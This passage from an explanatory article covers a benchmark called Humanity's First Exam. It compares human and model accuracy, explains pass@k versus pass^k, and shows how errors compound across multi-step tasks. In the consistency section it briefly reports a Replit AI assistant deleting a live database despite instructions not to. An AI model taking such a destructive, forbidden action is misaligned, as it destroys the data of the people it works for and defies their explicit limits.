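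The exam could also become outdated, since new models may soon solve all of it. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that models still get wrong. DeepMind also keeps 432 of the 544 questions private to limit contamination.

### How well did people do?

Four people answered each seed independently, with pen and paper but no calculator, web search or AI. They typically took a minute or two. On the 315 candidate seeds, they were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers then removed every seed that fewer than three of the four had solved. This selection helped raise human accuracy to 90.8% on the 136 seeds in the final exam.

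The 12 best models all scored higher than that on single answers, though over all 544 questions and not just the seeds. So most people can solve these questions with a little care, but they don't always get them right. No person answered the variants or answered the same seed four times, so there is no human score to compare with the 92.4%. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, the chance of getting all 16 right would be 21%. People's errors are probably concentrated too, which would make the true figure higher, but there is no reason to assume it would be close to 100%.

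The comparison is more useful for showing which tasks are hard for people and which are hard for models. People did best on the vision seeds (84%) and worst on mathematics and procedures (76%), while the models showed the opposite pattern, with 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and procedures. Across 19 categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Three of four people also named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

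Researchers often describe such uneven ability as "jagged". It looks strange mainly because people judge difficulty by their own abilities. Someone who can prove a theorem can almost certainly count mugs, but a model's proof is much weaker evidence that it can. Claude Fable 5.2, which led the Artificial Analysis index of mostly difficult work in November, came only ninth on this exam.

### When does consistency matter?

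Pass@k is more useful when someone can easily check the answers. Pass^k matters more when software acts on every answer without a check, especially if a mistake is hard to undo, because a model with a high average success rate can still make one. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

Consistency also matters when a task has many steps that must all succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

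| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The leading models scored 96% to 98% on single answers. If a model got each step of a task right at that rate and couldn't correct its mistakes, it would fail more than half of its tasks once they reached 17 steps at 96%, or 35 steps at 98%. But the exam's questions were chosen to be troublesome, and a model doing a real task can often notice and fix a mistake. If a check caught nine out of ten mistakes and the model then got those steps right, its success rate per step would rise from 97% to 99.7%, and its chance of finishing a 50-step task would rise from 22% to 86%.

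The best remedy depends on whether errors are scattered across questions or concentrated on a few. If a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent try, taking the majority of five answers would be right 94% of the time. Voting doesn't help with a question that the model always gets wrong. Asking GPT-6.2 Astra again would rarely help, so a company would do better to identify the inputs it tends to get wrong, such as photographs of overlapping objects, and have a person handle those.

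Whether models are becoming more consistent depends on the measure. Rabanser and colleagues found that over two years of new models, reliability improved much less than accuracy on tasks that involve using software. But on Humanity's First Exam, the chance of getting all 16 answers right (pass^k) rose from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Fable 5.2. These results are compatible because pass^k rises when a model becomes either more accurate or more consistent, while Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to separate consistency from accuracy.
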